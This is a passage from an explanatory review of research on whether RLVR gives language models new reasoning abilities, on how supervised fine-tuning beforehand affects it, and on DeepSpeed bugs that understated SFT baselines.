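Yue and colleagues left open whether much more RLVR would improve a model beyond its base model. Increasing the number of sampled answers per problem from 8 to 32 helped slightly, but the base model still scored higher at large k. *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (Hu, Gu and colleagues, 2026) cites work by Liu and colleagues in which trained models produced solutions that the base model did not. According to Wen and colleagues, Liu's team thought earlier experiments had stopped too soon and covered too few subjects, but also acknowledged some loss in pass@k.

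*What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) separates better reasoning from better formatting. After a short run of RLVR, most of the improvement was in formatting. The researchers then restarted training from the apparent plateau and continued for 2,000 steps. Accuracy rose from 30.0 to 40.8 per cent under scoring that accepted correct answers in the wrong format, so better formatting cannot explain this gain.

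Better reasoning on average may still come from skills the model already had. The same work examines 29 school mathematics problems on which a small Qwen model's most probable answer was wrong before RLVR and right afterwards. The untrained model solved all 29 at least once in 64 attempts. This supports Yue and colleagues' view, but the problems were an easy test of that view because the untrained model already solved them in about 23.5 per cent of single attempts, and RLVR should improve such near misses first.

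*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) proposes a curriculum, which usually means training on easier problems before harder ones. Suppose this raises the model's chance of solving a hard problem from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100. Its chance of at least one correct answer in 64 attempts (pass@64) rises from 0.6 to 47 per cent, and the model can start to learn from a problem that was previously almost useless for training. If this happens repeatedly, the original model's pass@64 does not set an upper limit on what it can learn, because each stage of training changes what the next stage can learn from. The paper's test for progress beyond the original limit is whether previously unsolved problems become solvable with the same number of attempts. This is stricter than looking for a higher average score, but it cannot rule out that the original model would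 have succeeded with more attempts.

### New skills from old ones

A model might also acquire a new ability by combining skills it already has, but the results so far conflict. In *OMEGA* (2025), reinforcement learning on separate mathematical skills often raised accuracy on each above 69 per cent. In almost all cases, though, the models failed problems that required two of these skills together, and their accuracy on problems that needed a new strategy mostly stayed near zero. Yuan and colleagues, however, found that RLVR could teach a model to combine basic skills it already had.

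*Select and Improve* (2026) helps explain the difference. It uses chains of calculations in a finite field, a number system with a limited set of values, where each result feeds into the next calculation. Some models saw two-part chains during SFT, and RLVR then greatly improved their performance on chains of three to five parts. Others learned only the separate calculations, and RLVR on the longer chains did not improve their performance.

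RLVR needs an occasional success to reinforce, which would explain this. A model that solves each part 80 per cent of the time and carries the results forward will complete a five-part chain about 33 per cent of the time, so RLVR has many successes to reinforce. But a model that never carries a result forward will almost never complete the chain, however well it does each part.

Hu and colleagues similarly conclude from other experiments with artificial tasks that RLVR extends a model's abilities only if SFT has supplied the basic skills. *Select and Improve* suggests that the model may also need a few examples of combining those skills.

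Artificial tasks let researchers control what a model has already learned. *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (2025) uses such tasks to vary the data at every stage of training. A model could apply its reasoning in a new context only if it had seen that context in pre-training, but a little exposure was enough. Adding a stage between pre-training and reinforcement learning improved results on the hardest unfamiliar problems by 10.8 per cent over reinforcement learning alone, with the same total computation. Because researchers know everything the model has seen in such an experiment, they can tell whether an ability is new. The results do not show how often RLVR produces new abilities in ordinary models, whose pre-training text may already contain examples of almost any combination of school-level skills.

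The evidence so far suggests that RLVR mostly makes a model's occasional successes dependable, as Morris and colleagues' experiment with 13 adjustable parameters also suggests. RLVR can also extend a skill to longer or harder cases if the model sometimes succeeds at shorter or easier ones. None of these experiments clearly shows RLVR producing an ability that the model had no part of before training. But most of them used models with 32 billion parameters or fewer, so they are weak evidence about the limits of much larger models or much longer training.

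### Does SFT beforehand help?

If RLVR depends on occasional successes, SFT should help most when the starting model has very few. Yu, Guo and colleagues (2026) review the recent evidence in *Supervised Fine-Tuning for Reasoning Large Language Models*. The mainstream view is that SFT provides basic reasoning behaviour and RLVR refines it. Several teams have also confirmed that the best score after SFT does not guarantee the best final model, and that versions from early in SFT are often better starting points for RLVR.

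Researchers disagree about whether SFT is always worthwhile. For models that reason about images, Yu and colleagues cite experiments in which SFT made later reinforcement learning less effective, and others in which reinforcement learning alone beat several combinations of the two. One team found that SFT helped weak base models and could harm strong ones. Kang and colleagues' results are compatible with this, since more SFT data improved Mistral's final score but not Qwen3's.

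Misra, Vinod and Dai, in *Reinforcement Learning Unlearns Corrupted SFT Reasoning*, tested how much the content of SFT matters. They added errors to worked solutions to school mathematics problems, for example by multiplying where the solution should divide, or by replacing the correct final answer with a wrong one. They made 361 versions of the training data, varying the type of error, its position and the share of examples affected. They trained a 1-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model on each version and then applied RLVR.

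After SFT on correct solutions, the model scored 43.6 per cent with two attempts at each question. After SFT on solutions that all contained errors, it averaged 13.8 per cent. Both groups scored about 60 per cent after RLVR. The correlation between scores before and after RLVR was close to zero, whether the model had 1 attempt or 32.

This is only weak evidence against Kang and colleagues' finding that pass@64 was a good predictor. Even the worst of the corrupted versions finished only 1.83 points below the version trained on correct solutions, so there was almost no difference to predict. Misra and colleagues also compared scores with the same number of attempts before and after RLVR, and did not test whether success in many attempts beforehand predicts success in one attempt afterwards.

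The recovery of the worst version is still surprising, because after SFT it solved only about 0.04 per cent of the questions in two attempts. The long training may explain the recovery. RLVR sampled eight answers at each of 40,000 steps, or 320,000 in all. Even at the model's initial success rate, about 60 would have been correct, which may have been enough for it to start improving.

Some SFT was still useful. RLVR without any SFT reached only 35.0 per cent, but RLVR after eight short examples with wrong sums, such as 655 + 115 = 26, reached 69.3. The examples could not have taught arithmetic. They probably helped by showing the model how to lay out an answer, since the scoring program accepted only an exact format. With 32 attempts the model without SFT reached 80.1 per cent, less than 10 points behind the others, so it could often solve the problems but did so unreliably.

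The smaller differences are less certain. Eight examples with correct sums led to only 60.9 per cent, and it is hard to see why wrong sums would work better, so chance may have affected these results. The study also used only one small model and one set of fairly easy problems. The base model could already solve 22 per cent of them in one attempt, which is a favourable start for RLVR.

### Results that came from software bugs

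Good SFT can matter a great deal on harder problems. Limozin, Durech and colleagues (2026) trained Llama 3.1 8B on competition mathematics in *SFT-then-RL Outperforms Mixed-Policy Methods for LLM Reasoning*. After SFT on DeepSeek-R1's solutions, the model solved about 60 per cent of the training problems at the start of RLVR and kept improving. They also tested two methods that mix worked solutions into reinforcement learning instead of using a separate SFT stage. Models trained that way started near zero and never passed 30 per cent in 500 steps.

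Several papers had reported that mixed methods beat SFT followed by RLVR. Limozin and colleagues traced much of that apparent advantage to faults in widely used training software, which had made the SFT models perform worse than they should have.

One fault was in DeepSpeed, a program for training models across many processors. To save memory, developers divide each batch of examples into smaller portions and add up the changes computed from each. Under certain settings, DeepSpeed used only the first portion and discarded the rest without warning. The other fault was in how the software averaged the loss across portions. If one portion has 100 tokens with an average loss of 1 and another has 900 tokens with an average loss of 2, the correct average is 1.9. The faulty software gave the two portions equal weight and got 1.5, so tokens in short answers counted too much.

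Limozin and colleagues repaired the faults one at a time and measured a Qwen model's average score on six benchmarks after SFT.

| Training software | Average score after SFT |
|---|---|
| Both faults present | 48.3 |
| Averaging repaired | 49.1 |
| Discarded portions restored | 53.4 |
| Both repaired | 54.0 |
| Separate software without the DeepSpeed fault | 53.8 |

With RLVR added, the properly trained Qwen model averaged 57.0 on mathematics, compared with 53.2 for the best of five mixed methods. For Llama, the figures were 43.7 and 21.5. With only 50 steps of RLVR instead of 500, Qwen still averaged 55.6. However, one mixed method did better on science and general knowledge, with 62.5 against 59.9.

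One weak comparison came from different SFT settings rather than a bug. The team had used a learning rate ten times lower and batches twice as large, among other changes, which together lowered the score by about 5.5 points. Limozin and colleagues could not fully check how the original teams had done SFT for two of the mixed methods. They also did not test mixed training on top of a properly fine-tuned model, which might do better still.

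In these experiments, a better score after SFT led to a better score after RLVR, unlike in Kang and colleagues' experiments with repeated data. The reason the SFT score improved seems to matter. Repairing the software let the model learn from examples it had been missing, whereas repeating the same examples many times mostly fitted the model more closely to them.

The DeepSpeed bug dates from September 2024, and DeepSpeed's developers have since accepted a fix. Because the bug affected ordinary SFT, other comparisons that used the same settings while it was present may also have underestimated what SFT can do.
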